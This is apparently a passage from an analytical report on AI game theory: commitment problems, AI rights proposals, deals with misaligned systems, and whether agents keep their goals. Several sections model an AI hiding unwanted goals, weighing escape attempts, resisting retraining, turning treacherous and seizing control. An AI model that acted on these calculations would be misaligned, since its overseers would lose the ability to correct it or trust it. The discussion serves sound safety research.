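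The staple maker attacks only because the shift in power is large and both makers lose fairly little by fighting. If the paperclip maker's chance of winning rose to 0.8 instead of 0.9, waiting would be worth up to 140 tons to the staple maker, as much as attacking. Waiting would also match attacking if each maker lost 25 tons by fighting instead of 20.

### What the rising side can offer

The paperclip maker expects only 20 tons from a war this year (0.2 × 200 − 20). It would do better to give up all of this year's delivery and bind itself to leave the staple maker 40 tons of next year's.

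| | Staple maker gets | Paperclip maker gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| War this year | 140 | 20 | 160 |
| Peace with no binding promise | At most 130 | At least 70 | 200 |
| Peace with a binding promise of 40 tons | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Peace with a binding promise of 60 tons | 160 | 40 | 200 |

If the staple maker is promised 40 tons, it is indifferent between peace and war, and if it is promised more, it has a reason to wait. The paperclip maker still prefers peace as long as it promises less than 80 tons. Nash's bargaining solution would set the promise at 60 tons, which gives each side half of the 40 tons they save by not fighting.

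While it is weak, the paperclip maker therefore has an instrumental reason to accept a cooperative constraint. Any other agent in its position would have the same reason, even if it didn't want paperclips, as long as its goal required wire and more wire served that goal better.

The paperclip maker could also prevent the war in other ways. If it had 10 tons in storage, it could hand them over now, and the staple maker would get 110 tons this year and up to 30 next year. Or it could leave some of its machines unbuilt, so that it would win a war next year only 80% of the time and could insist on no more than 60 tons. In both cases it could still end up with 60 tons overall. Handing over tons in advance requires no promise, but the weaker side may have nothing to hand over. If the paperclip maker leaves machines unbuilt, it has to promise not to build them later, but the staple maker may find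 it easier to watch a building site than to predict how the paperclip maker will behave.

The staple maker doesn't have to be certain that the paperclip maker will keep its promise. Suppose the paperclip maker promises 60 tons and would leave the staple maker nothing if it broke its word. The staple maker will hold off if it thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that the promise will be kept. If the promise were 80 tons, a 50% chance would be enough. But a paperclip maker that meant to break its promise would offer 80 tons just as readily, so a generous offer is not evidence of good faith.

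### Keeping the promise once strong

A year later, the paperclip maker has its machines and has promised the staple maker 40 tons. If it keeps the promise, it gets 60 tons. If it breaks the promise, it can insist on at least 70 and perhaps all 100, because the staple maker would now expect to lose 10 tons by fighting. Breaking the promise would therefore gain the paperclip maker 10 to 40 tons. The promise kept the staple maker from attacking last year, and breaking it now would not undo that benefit.

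The paperclip maker had the same incentive to break its word on Wednesday, when its neighbor was about to leave. As before, it will keep its word if it has already changed its program or goals to make sure it does.

But a shift in power makes such binding harder. Last year the staple maker could at best inspect the paperclip maker while it was weak. The paperclip maker may have redesigned itself since then, and may now be able to easily remove a safeguard that once held it. So the staple maker needed to know how the paperclip maker would behave after any changes it made to itself. An outside court would face a similar problem, because it would have to collect its fine when the paperclip maker was at its strongest.

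The paperclip maker would do even better with a constraint that only looked permanent, so it has an instrumental reason to accept a real one only if the staple maker can tell the difference. Once the paperclip maker is strong, it may no longer have a reason to keep the constraint, so the constraint must be one that it cannot or will not remove.

### Trade between humans and AI systems

Humans may now be in the staple maker's position. They can still switch off AI systems, but may not be able to once those systems are more capable. Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) argues that the law makes this situation more dangerous. Companies own their AI systems and may delete or retrain any system whose goals differ from theirs, and the state will back them. A capable system with different goals therefore has reason to disempower humans first. The paper models this conflict as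 a prisoner's dilemma with the two makers' payoffs multiplied by a thousand.

Salib and Goldstein doubt that a legal right not to be deleted would reassure such a system. Honoring the right would leave humans worse off whenever it mattered, so the system would expect them to withdraw it. If humans also expected the system to become more powerful, they would have a reason to strike while they still could. Salib and Goldstein call this a Thucydides Trap, after the historian who thought that Athens' growing power, and Sparta's alarm at it, had made war inevitable.

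They add that in some cases no right of this kind could keep the peace. Suppose attacking a peaceful opponent brings 3,999 units instead of 5,000. Humans would have to give up at least 1,000 of these to make obedience as good for the system as rebellion, which would leave them with at most 2,999. They could get 3,000 by leaving the system alone, so they would no longer want the arrangement.

The two sides also could not sign a contract not to attack each other, because the winner of a war would leave no court to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein propose instead giving AI systems the rights to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damage. A system could then trade a vaccine design for computing power, for instance, and a court could enforce the bargain. In their model, each exchange brings each side 3 units, while a successful surprise attack brings the attacker 5,000 and ends all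 trade. After 1,667 exchanges, trade has brought each side more than the attack would have.

This calculation gives later exchanges the same weight as earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally only increase the number of exchanges needed, but sometimes no number would be enough. If each exchange counts 0.999 times as much as the one before, endless trade is worth only 3/(1 − 0.999) = 3,000. That ratio has to exceed 0.9994 for endless trade to be worth more than 5,000. This may be possible, because they imagine many billions of exchanges, and very little might change between one and the next.

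Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that even if trade is worth more than an attack, the two sides are in an assurance game, where mutual attack remains an equilibrium. If lasting trade is worth 10,000, a side should cooperate if it thinks the chance that the other will cooperate is more than one in six. If trade is worth only 5,001, it has to be 99.9% sure that the other will cooperate. They therefore recommend granting the rights early, while humans could still dominate the systems, because giving up that advantage would be a sacrifice that signals humans' intentions.

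Granting AI systems rights early raises the worry that humans could not take those rights back. One reply is that people would unite and override the rights if AI systems did something frightening enough. That possibility makes an early grant less risky for humans, but it also gives AI systems less reason to rely on it.

### Whether trade solves the commitment problem

Salib and Goldstein expect trade to avoid the Thucydides Trap because it makes both sides richer. Suppose that peaceful trade adds 6 tons a year to the two makers' combined total. The staple maker can then get up to 106 tons this year and 36 next year, after the paperclip maker has taken its 70. It prefers peace, which is worth up to 142 tons over the two years. But if the paperclip maker's machines will leave it with no use for trade next year, peace is worth at most 106 + 30 = 136 tons to the staple maker, which then attacks.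 In this example, trade prevents the attack only if the weaker side will still have something to sell after the shift.

Whether an AI system would keep its agreements with humans as it gains power may depend on what it lacks. Salib and Goldstein imagine a system that wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible. If it is short of computer chips, it may gain by paying humans to maintain its machines, because humans don't need those chips to live. If it is short of energy, humans compete with it for what it needs most, and it would do better to seize the power supply. Salib and Goldstein accept that a system facing no serious limits or risks would have no reason to trade with humans.

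The strongest objection to Salib and Goldstein's proposal is that a system could use its rights to grow rich, then use its wealth to become so powerful that it no longer needed or feared humans. It would attack later than it would have without rights, but with a better chance of winning. Salib and Goldstein reply that conflict is almost certain without rights, so at worst the rights delay it. That reply depends on their assumption that the starting position is a prisoner's dilemma. They mention that one could model it as an assurance game instead, in which case humans might have avoided the conflict without granting rights.

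They also propose attaching duties to the rights. For example, the law could forbid AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight, and a system that disobeyed could lose its property or its license to trade. Humans could also prepare to cripple the production of advanced chips if a system attacked them. The ban on self-improvement resembles the paperclip maker's offer to leave some machines unbuilt. It would work only if humans could detect violations while still able to punish them.

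The evidence about people is encouraging but limited. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today, and in a randomized trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But the First World War, which Salib and Goldstein list as a possible preventive war, broke out between countries that traded heavily with each other. And none of these cases involves a group that expected that it would eventually not need the other at all.

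In this report's terms, trade gives an AI system an incentive to cooperate but doesn't bind it. An enforceable contract can bind the system, for example to deliver a vaccine, but only while the system has reason to leave the courts in place.

### Deals with misaligned systems

A developer could also make a deal with an AI system it suspects of having unwanted goals. Researchers have proposed that such a system might disclose those goals or help with safety research, and that the developer would later spend some resources on the system's goals in return.

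A system that expects its developer to replace it is the side losing power, because it may never have a better chance to act than now. Suppose an escape attempt has a 5% chance of gaining it 1,000 units of whatever it values and otherwise gains it nothing. The attempt has an expected value of 50 units. If the developer offers 200 units for a confession, the system should accept as long as it thinks the developer is at least 25% likely to deliver them.

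An AI system offered payment for revealing unwanted goals may doubt that the developer will keep its promise. Under the law as Salib and Goldstein describe it, the system cannot enforce the promise, and its owner could take back the payment or delete the system. Developers also test their systems with invented situations, so the system might suspect that the offer is another test. The developer could make the promise more credible by having a third party hold the payment or by building a record of keeping such promises. The developer also needs assurance that the system is being honest, because it might confess to something trivial and hide the rest, or invent an unwanted goal to get paid.

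Cano's *On Bilateral Contractualism as a Condition for Alignment* turns this idea into a general principle for training AI. A common training method rewards a system when people approve of its answers, but a system could learn to earn that approval while pursuing another goal. If admitting to that goal leads to retraining or deletion, the system has reason to hide it. Cano therefore proposes that a system should expect to do at least as well by cooperating as by deceiving. Developers could respond to an admission with temporary restrictions and further tests before considering deletion, and could count voluntary disclosure as a success. He calls this arrangement bilateral contractualism, although it doesn't require the two sides to negotiate or the system to have any moral status.

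Cano answers three objections. Current systems may not reason strategically enough for the argument to apply, so he offers it mainly as a guide for future ones. Lighter penalties for honesty don't mean tolerating harmful goals, because human safety limits still apply. He claims only that his approach would produce more honesty than punishing every divergence equally, not that it would guarantee it.

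The terms also have to change as the system becomes more capable. Suppose an honest system can expect 30 units of what it values, while successful deception would get it 100 and failed deception would get it nothing. Honesty is the better choice if deception works less than 30% of the time. If the system improves until deception works 50% of the time, the developer has to offer at least 50 units to keep it honest. Cano describes the "treacherous turn", the point at which a system that has been hiding its goal does better by pursuing it openly. But he proposes nothing that would make the system keep the agreement at that point, or make the developer keep treating honest systems leniently.

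His account also leaves unclear how much an honest system could keep. He wants disclosure to lead to remediation or supervised correction instead of destruction. But if correction replaces the system's goal with one its developer prefers, the system may lose as much, judged by its current goal, as it would if it were deleted.

### Sparing the weak as insurance

Suppose the paperclip maker has become so strong that nobody in the district can bind it, punish it or offer it anything it wants. It might still have a reason to spare the staple maker, because it could one day meet a stronger agent, and that agent might judge it by how it had treated those in its power.

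Let *c* be what the paperclip maker gives up by sparing the staple maker, *m* the chance of such a meeting, and *b* the benefit of arriving with a good record instead of a bad one. Sparing the staple maker is worthwhile if *mb* > *c*. If the paperclip maker gives up 40 tons and the chance of a meeting is 1%, the good record has to be worth more than 4,000 tons. A large agent may meet this condition easily. Suppose a paperclip maker has a million tons that a stronger agent could confiscate. Even if the chance of losing them for a bad record is only one in ten thousand, it should spare its neighbor, because the expected loss is 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100 tons, which is more than 40. An agent that owns more has more to lose from a bad record, and it gives up a smaller share of its holdings by sparing a small neighbor.

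However, the stronger agent might instead reward agents that gathered resources quickly, or it might want the staple maker's wire for itself and penalize the mercy that let it be used up. Let *s* be the chance that the stronger agent rewards mercy and *u* the chance that it penalizes mercy by the same amount. The condition becomes *mb*(*s* − *u*) > *c*. In the last example, *mb* is 100 and *c* is 40, so the chance of a reward must exceed the chance of a penalty by more than 40 percentage points. If the paperclip maker has no idea what the stronger agent wants, *s* and *u* are equal and it has no reason to insure.

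The stronger agent's power also makes it less clear why it would care whether the paperclip maker keeps to limits it could break. Proof of this might matter to someone choosing a trading partner, but an agent that could take all the paperclip maker's wire has little need to trust it. The stronger agent might reward mercy because it fears meeting an agent stronger still, which would give each agent in the chain a reason to spare those below it. This chain could collapse if one agent knew that it was the strongest. That agent would have nothing to insure against, so the agent below it could expect no reward for mercy, and neither could any agent further down. Similarly, a known last round can undo cooperation in all earlier rounds of a repeated game.

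### The cosmic host

In his draft *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) considers the largest version of this idea. He uses "cosmic host" to mean a being or group of beings whose preferences or agreements prevail across all of existence. The host might consist of advanced civilizations, superintelligent machines or gods. If we live in a computer simulation, it might include whoever runs the simulation. Bostrom thinks a host probably exists, partly because the universe may be so large that it contains many advanced civilizations.

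Most of the host may be unable to reach us now, but some of it might later, for instance when our civilization meets an older one. Members of the host might also predict our behavior and respond to their predictions without ever meeting us. Bostrom concludes that if the host has norms, we have both prudential and moral reasons to respect them and to build a superintelligence that does the same. The prudential reasons don't depend on caring about morality, so they would also apply to the paperclip maker if the host could affect how many paperclips it made.

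Bostrom expects the host to care less about a new AI's goals than about how cooperative it is. But much of his paper shows how little we know about what the host would reward. Its norms might give more weight to its more powerful members, for example. If efforts to align AI usually fail, and the failures all produce machines with the same goal, a host made up of such machines might welcome another one. An agent that treated humans well would then have no special claim on the host's favor. The essay *What can we say about the cosmic host* objects more broadly that the idea relies on assumptions that need better support, about what advanced AI systems and aliens want and whether they would think alike.

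The prudential reasons may also weaken as an agent learns more. Bostrom notes that some of them depend on kinds of uncertainty that a better-informed civilization might not have. Similarly, an AI system that behaves well in case its developers are watching has less reason to do so as it gets better at telling when they are.

Bostrom adds that the host might judge how an agent reached its decision as well as the decision itself, and remarks that "game theory may be morally suspect." If the host does, a paperclip maker that spared its neighbor only after checking that *mb* exceeded *c* might get no reward. It would then have an instrumental reason to become an agent that spared the weak without making the calculation, since it would have to do so to qualify for the reward.

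## Check whether the agent has reason to keep its goals

The paperclip maker had a reason to leave its neighbor's wire alone when the situation repeated, because it expected to want paperclips on every later night. But a merger required it to start wanting something else. So we need to know whether an agent has instrumental reason to keep its current final goal. The usual answer is that it does, with a few exceptions.

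Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would have certain "basic drives," including one to protect their own goals. By a drive he meant a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. *Instrumental succession* explains that people objected to the word because it suggests human motives, and that Bostrom restated the drives as instrumental values. He notes that nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, although doing so serves many goals.

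The argument is that if an agent keeps its goal, it will work toward that goal in the future, which makes success more likely. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) puts this in terms of future versions of the agent, which will help only if they want the same thing. The argument applies only to final goals. If the paperclip maker planned to buy wire from one mill and finds a cheaper one, it has good reason to change its plan.

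If the paperclip maker gives each night 0.9 times the weight of the night before, three tons of wire a night are worth 30 tons to it, as before, with 3 from tonight and 27 from later nights. Suppose a technician offers to rewrite it tonight as a staple maker. By its current goal, it would lose the 27 tons, so it should refuse unless the technician also gives it more than 27 extra tons of wire to make into paperclips tonight. With a weight of 0.5, the later nights are worth only 3 tons, and 4 extra tons would be enough. An agent that cares about nothing after tonight would lose nothing by the change, so wire for one extra paperclip would be enough.

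Bostrom thinks keeping one's goal is in a sense more fundamental than staying alive, at least for software. A program that can copy itself loses little when one machine breaks if a copy elsewhere has the same goal. But copying also gives the program less reason to keep its own goal. If the paperclip maker left a faithful copy in charge of its factory, it could change its own goal to making staples and lose few paperclips.

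Apart from the cases already mentioned, where other agents' trust or preferences are at stake, he allows that an agent may change its final goals if one of them is about what its own goals should be, or if storing part of its goal takes more resources than that part is worth. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* adds a case in which Sia wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible, but pressing either button makes her want only to press the other. She could keep her goal by pressing neither button, but then she would never achieve it. If she lets her goal change, she presses the left button every other time.

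### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goal, even in ordinary cases. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. Believers in instrumental convergence want their thesis to cover agents with bizarre goals, so they can appeal only to means-rationality. Applied to the paperclip maker, the argument runs as follows:

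1. An agent is means-irrational only if it fails to take a required means to a goal that it has.
2. On Monday the paperclip maker wants paperclips, and it makes as many as it can.
3. On Monday night it drops this goal.
4. On Tuesday it makes no paperclips, but it no longer has the goal of making them.
5. So it never fails to take a required means to a goal that it has, and it is not means-irrational.

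The conclusion is only that an agent makes no instrumental mistake by dropping its goal, not that AI systems will drop theirs. In discussing the paper, Southan accepts that keeping a goal normally makes success more likely and is usually rational.

The argument may seem wrong because we think of people, who have other reasons to keep their goals. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill, but he presumably believed that killing is wrong, which would give him a moral reason not to become a killer. A person who gives up a worthwhile goal may also have a worse life. An agent with no moral beliefs and no welfare has neither reason, and the instrumental convergence thesis is supposed to apply to such agents too.

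### Deciding while one still has the goal

The obvious reply is that the paperclip maker decides on Monday night, when it still wants paperclips. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and the wall will stay half painted. If she decides not to press the button, she forgoes a necessary means to something she still wants at that moment.

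Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. They agree that an agent is normally irrational if it deprives itself of the means it will later need for its goal. Marian would be irrational to throw away her brushes, for example, because on the second day she would still want a blue wall but couldn't paint it. They hold that losing the goal itself is different, because she won't have the goal on the day she fails to paint the wall, and so she never fails at anything she is trying to do at the time.

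But whether a choice is rational depends on what the agent wanted and believed when she made it, not on whether she achieves her goal. If Marian presses the button and paints the wall, but rain washes it clean, she has failed without making any mistake. If she throws away her brushes, she has been irrational, even if a neighbor happens to paint the wall blue and she gets what she wanted. By this standard she should press the button, whatever she wants on the second day.

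The same is true of the paperclip maker, because its goal is about the number of paperclips, not how often it fails at its own projects. Whether an agent has reason to keep its goal depends on how it scores the time after the goal changes. Suppose the technician now offers, without payment, to make the paperclip maker want dust, which settles in its yard at 100 units a night. The weight on each later night is 0.9 as before, and a unit of dust would satisfy the new goal as much as a ton of wire satisfies the present one.

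| How the agent scores the future | Keeps its goal | Changes its goal |
|---|---|---|
| It counts only tonight | 3 | 3 |
| It scores later nights by the goal it has now | 30 | 3 |
| It scores later nights by the goal it will have then | 30 | 903 |

Only an agent of the middle type has reason to refuse a change of goal. According to *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, an entity that aims only to maximize its present measure of success, and can foresee the effect of changing that measure, would never choose to change it. The agent in the last row would look for the easiest goal it could find.

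Southan denies that the argument assumes either of the other two types. The agent may look ahead, but it treats a failure to make paperclips as irrelevant once it no longer wants them, so dropping the goal neither satisfies nor frustrates anything it wants. Such an agent is conceivable, but it cares about paperclips in an odd way. Tonight it wouldn't mind if its factory closed forever tomorrow, as long as it stopped caring about paperclips at the same moment. Some critics have answered that an aim held so lightly isn't a goal.

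In reply to one of them, Southan found it plausible that engineers will build AI systems of the middle type, since people are already roughly like that. But this is a prediction about what engineers will build, and Omohundro and Bostrom wanted a conclusion that would hold even for an AI unlike anything we know.

The last step of the timing argument is also open to doubt. Andreou (2023) discusses Sergio Tenenbaum's idea that someone may be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment during it. Suppose the paperclip maker changes its goal every morning. On Monday it builds half a paperclip machine, on Tuesday it takes this apart to build half a staple machine, and on Wednesday it starts again. Each day it takes the best means to that day's goal, but after a year it has made nothing, so something has gone wrong over the year even if the agent made no mistake on any single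 day.

The timing problem is therefore a much stronger objection to the claim that any rational agent *must* keep its goal than to the claim that most agents have *a reason* to, which Southan mostly accepts.

### How strong the reason is

Gallow's argument, which draws Sia's desires at random, gives some support to this weaker claim. In both the earlier and later versions, Sia is somewhat biased towards keeping the desires she has. By this Gallow means that when she chooses among *n* acts, she has a better than 1/*n* chance of choosing the favored one. With four acts, that chance is more than 25%, but it could still be below 50%.

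Counting outcomes, as we did for an agent deciding whether to accept a constraint, shows where such a bias can come from. Suppose that Sia will later choose between two outcomes if she keeps her desires, and that if she lets someone change them, her new desires will lead her to a third outcome she can already foresee. There is then a two in three chance that her current favorite of the three is one of the two she can reach by keeping her desires. With nine outcomes to choose from instead of two, the chance rises to nine in ten. So an agent with many decisions ahead of it has more reason to want its future self to share its current desires.

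She might still prefer to change, because her desires can also concern what she does. If she cared only about results, and could reach the same results with either set of desires, she could not do better by letting someone with different desires choose. The only exceptions would be cases like the two buttons, where the change of goal itself brings about what she wants.

None of this shows how far Sia would go to protect her goal. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* raises a similar doubt about Gallow's finding that Sia favors keeping her options open. People also value their options, and sometimes act to preserve them, without being willing to cause a catastrophe to do so. A paperclip maker that values its later work at 27 tons will not spend 28 tons on guards to keep the technician out.

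### Whether artificial agents have fixed goals

So far each maker has had one goal, and the only question was whether to keep it. Real AI systems may be different. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that goals belong in the first place to living things, which must keep rebuilding themselves or die. A thirsty animal will travel far to find water, while a river does nothing to refill itself in a drought. Evolution has also given animals internal tests that stand in for natural selection. Bitterness, for instance, makes an animal spit out a berry before the berry can poison it.

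Large language models do not have to maintain themselves in this way. Heylighen holds that they have no goals of their own and take their goals from their users' requests. They would then have no drive to preserve themselves, and presumably no goal to defend against revision. He also thinks that no computer could work with a realistic measure of value, because the possible consequences of an act in the open world multiply faster than any machine can evaluate them. He infers that the instrumental convergence thesis does not apply to real intelligence.

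The second argument doesn't establish its conclusion, because the paperclip maker can see that it will make fewer paperclips as a staple maker without evaluating every possible future. The first argument doesn't show that a language model has nothing to protect, because a goal that comes from somebody else can still last. If a system is told to make as many paperclips as possible this year, and it pursues that result, a new instruction in March would reduce its output.

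An agent whose goal is really to follow the latest instruction, though, would lose nothing when its instructions change. An onlooker can always describe an agent as having had one such goal throughout. *Terminal goal vs Intelligence* gives the example of an agent that makes cups until 2025 and paperclips after that, which we could describe as having a single dated goal all along. This description fits the agent's output whether or not the agent accepted the switch in advance, but an agent able to prevent the switch would have let it happen only if it already accepted it in 2024.

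Some AI researchers have another reason to doubt that learning systems have one fixed goal. Training strengthens whatever internal processes led to rewarded behavior, and different processes may take over in different situations. The system could end up with a loose collection of aims, none of which overrides the rest. It might even add new aims to serve its old ones. Similarly, a person brought up not to steal or kill gets little guidance from those rules when choosing between two charities. They may adopt a general principle, such as doing the most good, and then restrict it wherever it would require stealing.

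Others expect unstable goals to become stable as a system becomes more capable. Suppose Alice turns into a werewolf at every full moon. Human Alice has reason to lock up the werewolf or find a cure, and the werewolf has reason to prevent this. Each wants to make her own goals permanent, and the changes stop once one of them can do so. This assumes that Alice knows she will change and has the skill to alter herself, so it may describe a very advanced system better than an ordinary one.

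Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, make the most detailed case that goals could last. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They argue that institutions run by such systems could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Digital error correction would keep the record of those values intact, and copies in many places would protect it from accidents.

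Finnveden and colleagues take seriously the possibility that an AI system's values would still drift. Human values seem to be spread over many habits and intuitions, which new experiences can shift. If AI systems are similar, learning about the world might change what they want. An institution could respond by regularly resetting its systems to an earlier state, having some systems test others, or putting important decisions to a vote. Suppose each copy of a system has a 10% chance of having drifted, independently of the rest. A majority will have drifted in 2.8% of votes among three copies, but in only about 0.03% of votes among eleven. Voting won't help if the same discovery pushes every copy in the same direction. To prevent that, they suggest that a very cautious institution could keep its systems away from unsettling ideas, and in the extreme case give up philosophy or even technological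 progress.

Finnveden and colleagues claim only that such stability is feasible, not that it is likely, and they assume that someone has learned how to give AI systems the intended goals. The institution they describe also faces no serious rivals and has many systems that check one another, whereas the paperclip maker competes with a neighbor and so has to keep learning. Both they and Heylighen could be right, because Heylighen is writing about current language models and they are writing about what people with ample resources could build later.

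### Three kinds of goal instability

People use "unstable goals" for situations that give an agent quite different reasons. An agent may be in any of these positions:

- it does not yet know what its final goal is;
- it expects its goal to change in a way that it does not endorse;
- it expects its goal to change in a way that it does endorse.

Here, an agent endorses a change if, judged by the goals it has now, it would rather let the change happen than prevent it.

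Bostrom suggests that people often let their goals drift because they don't know precisely what those goals are. Similarly, engineers could build a machine to make whichever fastener its owner prefers, without telling it which one that is. Suppose it has ten days to work and estimates a 60% chance that the owner prefers paperclips. If it starts on paperclips at once, it can expect six days of useful output. If it first spends a day finding out, it gets nine. So it has good reason to revise its opinion about its goal rather than defend its first guess. Stuart Russell and others have proposed building AI systems this way, so that they treat human behavior as evidence about what they should pursue.

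If the paperclip maker learns that the technician will turn it into a staple maker on Thursday whether or not it agrees, more information won't give it reason to accept the change. Omohundro and Bostrom's argument for goal preservation then applies in full. The paperclip maker has reason to stop the technician if doing so would sacrifice fewer paperclips than the change would. Otherwise, it has reason to turn as much wire as it can into paperclips before Thursday.

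People who decide to have a child often expect a change they endorse. Bostrom notes that they may expect to love the child for its own sake, even if they don't much like children now. They might want to become people who care in that way, or want a life they can't have without changing. An agent can also endorse a change for cruder reasons. If the technician offers the paperclip maker 30 extra tons of paperclips tonight for becoming a staple maker, it should accept, even though it won't care about those paperclips by the end of the week.

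An agent can mistake one of these positions for another. A technician might alter the paperclip maker slightly each night and leave it convinced each morning that it had only discovered what it always wanted. The agent could check by keeping a copy of itself from before the alterations, telling the copy everything it has learned since, and asking whether the copy agrees. Finnveden and colleagues recommend this for institutions that worry about drift. The answer might depend on how the copy is told the facts, so they suggest running several copies, informing each in a different way, and having them debate.

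## Work out what changeable goals do to agreements

An agent that does not yet know its final goal may have more reason to accept fair rules than one that does. Suppose the machine that has to make whichever fastener its owner prefers thinks paperclips, staples, nails and screws are equally likely. Before it can find out which, the makers in its district have to settle a permanent rule for sharing the local wire. Under an open rule, 3 tons go into each product. The alternative is to give one product's makers permanent first claim on the wire. Then 6 tons go into that product, 1 ton goes into each of the others, and guarding the privilege uses up the rest.

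The machine wants as much wire as possible to go into the right fastener, whoever makes it. The open rule gives it 3 tons whichever fastener proves right. If it entrenches paperclips, it can expect

0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 1 = 2.25 tons,

and entrenching any of the other three is worth the same. So it should support the open rule, even though it cares nothing for fairness or for the other makers.

This reason disappears once the machine has a fairly good idea of its goal. If it gives its likeliest goal a probability of *c*, entrenching that goal is worth 6*c* + (1 − *c*) = 1 + 5*c*, which exceeds the open rule's 3 when *c* is above 0.4. Seeing a paperclip on the owner's desk might be enough evidence. And if the machine learns on Friday that the owner wants paperclips, the open rule gives it 3 tons less than entrenchment would from then on, so it will repeal the rule if it can. Uncertainty gives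 the machine a reason to accept the constraint, but something else has to keep it from repealing the constraint later.

### Choosing rules before knowing what they will do

In *The Calculus of Consent*, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock (1962) used uncertainty of this kind to explain why people accept constitutions. They argued that people will agree in advance to rules that sometimes work against them, as long as they expect to gain more than they lose. The argument applies to both egoists and altruists, provided that they want different things from collective decisions, so it would also apply to an agent whose goal is to make paperclips.

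The book's sixth chapter, *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, explains why such people would choose general rules. Someone choosing a voting rule can't tell whether they will win or lose each later vote, so they choose the rule that would be best for a person who wins some votes and loses others more or less at random. Buchanan and Tullock compare people choosing a constitution to players who settle the rules of a game before they play it.

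People would support a rule that favored their own side only if six conditions held. They would have to foresee the issues that will come up, know how the general rule would settle some of them, dislike some of those results, and know another rule that would do better on those issues. Their gain would also have to outweigh any losses under the other rule on all remaining issues, and everyone else would have to agree to it. Buchanan and Tullock think people may often meet the first four conditions. The fifth is harder because it requires near-omniscience, and the sixth excludes rules designed to benefit a particular person or small group. The fastener machine fails the fifth condition while *c* is below 0.4. Above that, it would want to entrench paperclips but would still need the staple makers' consent.

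The same reasoning suggests how hard a rule should be to change. If a decision needs more people's consent, others are less likely to use it to harm you, but reaching it takes more time and bargaining. When nearly everyone must agree, bargaining becomes very difficult because each person can hold out for better terms. Buchanan and Tullock conclude that people would require near-unanimity for decisions about property, where they could lose a great deal, and accept a lower threshold for routine matters. The fastener machine likewise has reason to make the protection of wire stores very hard to repeal, while letting a few makers decide when to mend the road.

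Buchanan and Tullock imagine people who are mainly unsure of their future position, while John Rawls imagines people who also don't know what they want. In his thought experiment, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, people choose principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their class, talents and even values. Rawls thought they could still choose because they know they will need primary goods, which help people pursue almost any plan of life. Wire is a primary good for the fastener machine. Rawls's list for people covers basic rights and freedoms, powers and opportunities, money, and the social conditions that let them respect themselves.

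Critics such as Alasdair MacIntyre and Michael Sandel replied that nobody can choose such principles rationally without knowing their own main purposes. But people can know that they will need security, for instance, without knowing what they will do with it. Similarly, the fastener machine can calculate that the open rule is worth 3 without knowing what it will make. An agent can only do this calculation if it has a list of candidate goals and some idea of how each rule would serve them.

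Rawls's people also differ from the machine in why they are ignorant. Rawls hides facts about themselves from them to make the bargain fair, because people who knew they were rich or powerful would use that advantage to demand better terms. An agent that knows it wants paperclips has no instrumental reason to choose as if it didn't know. The argument therefore applies only to agents that really are uncertain.

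An agent's attitude to risk matters too. Rawls thought people behind the veil would judge arrangements by their worst possible outcome. By that standard, the machine should support the open rule even if it is 99% sure that it wants paperclips, because the worst result is 3 tons under the open rule and 1 ton under the alternative. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people behind a veil would instead judge arrangements by their average outcome, as the machine does in the calculation above. An agent that simply wants as much as possible has no reason to be as cautious as Rawls's people.

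### Power serves all four goals too

As Sharadin points out, Rawls's argument about primary goods has the same form as Bostrom's about resources, although Rawls draws a hopeful conclusion and Bostrom an alarming one. The fastener machine could follow Bostrom's reasoning by seizing the whole wire supply now and deciding later what to make. Suppose controlling the wire is worth 4 tons whichever fastener proves right, after subtracting the resources used to take and guard it.

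| Probability of the likeliest goal | Open rule | Entrench that goal | Seize control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 2.25 | 4 |
| 40% | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 60% | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 80% | 3 | 5 | 4 |

Seizing control beats the open rule in every row. Comparing the options by their worst results, as Rawls would, doesn't change this, because the worst result of seizing control is also 4. Uncertainty about goals favors whatever is useful for many goals, which includes control as well as an open rule. Rawls's list of primary goods includes powers, but he meant the powers of offices in a just society, not control over everyone else.

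This is a serious objection, but it assumes that the attempt will succeed. Suppose a failed attempt would leave only 1 ton for the right fastener. If the chance of success is *s*, the attempt is worth 4*s* + (1 − *s*) = 1 + 3*s*, so it beats the open rule only if *s* exceeds two thirds. If four equally strong machines all tried to take control and only one could succeed, each could expect 1.75 tons, which is less than it would get under the open rule.

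Buchanan and Tullock accepted a similar limit, writing that a dominant group with purely economic motives would never rationally choose rules that gave weaker people an equal say. They thought their theory could still apply to a divided society if people could move between groups, since someone who is strong now might be weak later. A change of goals does not by itself shift power in this way, because a machine that controls the wire supply still controls it after discovering that it wants screws.

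### A change the agent does not want

Suppose instead that the machine knows it wants paperclips now and that a technician will make it want staples, nails or screws next week. Its choice between the two rules depends on which goal it uses to judge them.

| The machine's position | Open rule | Entrench paperclips |
|---|---|---|
| It does not know which of the four goals it has | 3 | 2.25 |
| It will stop wanting paperclips, and judges by its present goal | 3 | 6 |
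| It will stop wanting paperclips, and judges by its later goal | 3 | 1 |

A machine that does not endorse the change to its goal is in the second row. Uncertainty about whether it will want staples, nails or screws gives it no reason to support the open rule, because none of these has any value under its present goal. It should entrench paperclips while it can. A machine that accepted the change in return for extra paperclips is also in the second row. Only a machine that wants to serve whatever it comes to care about is in the third.

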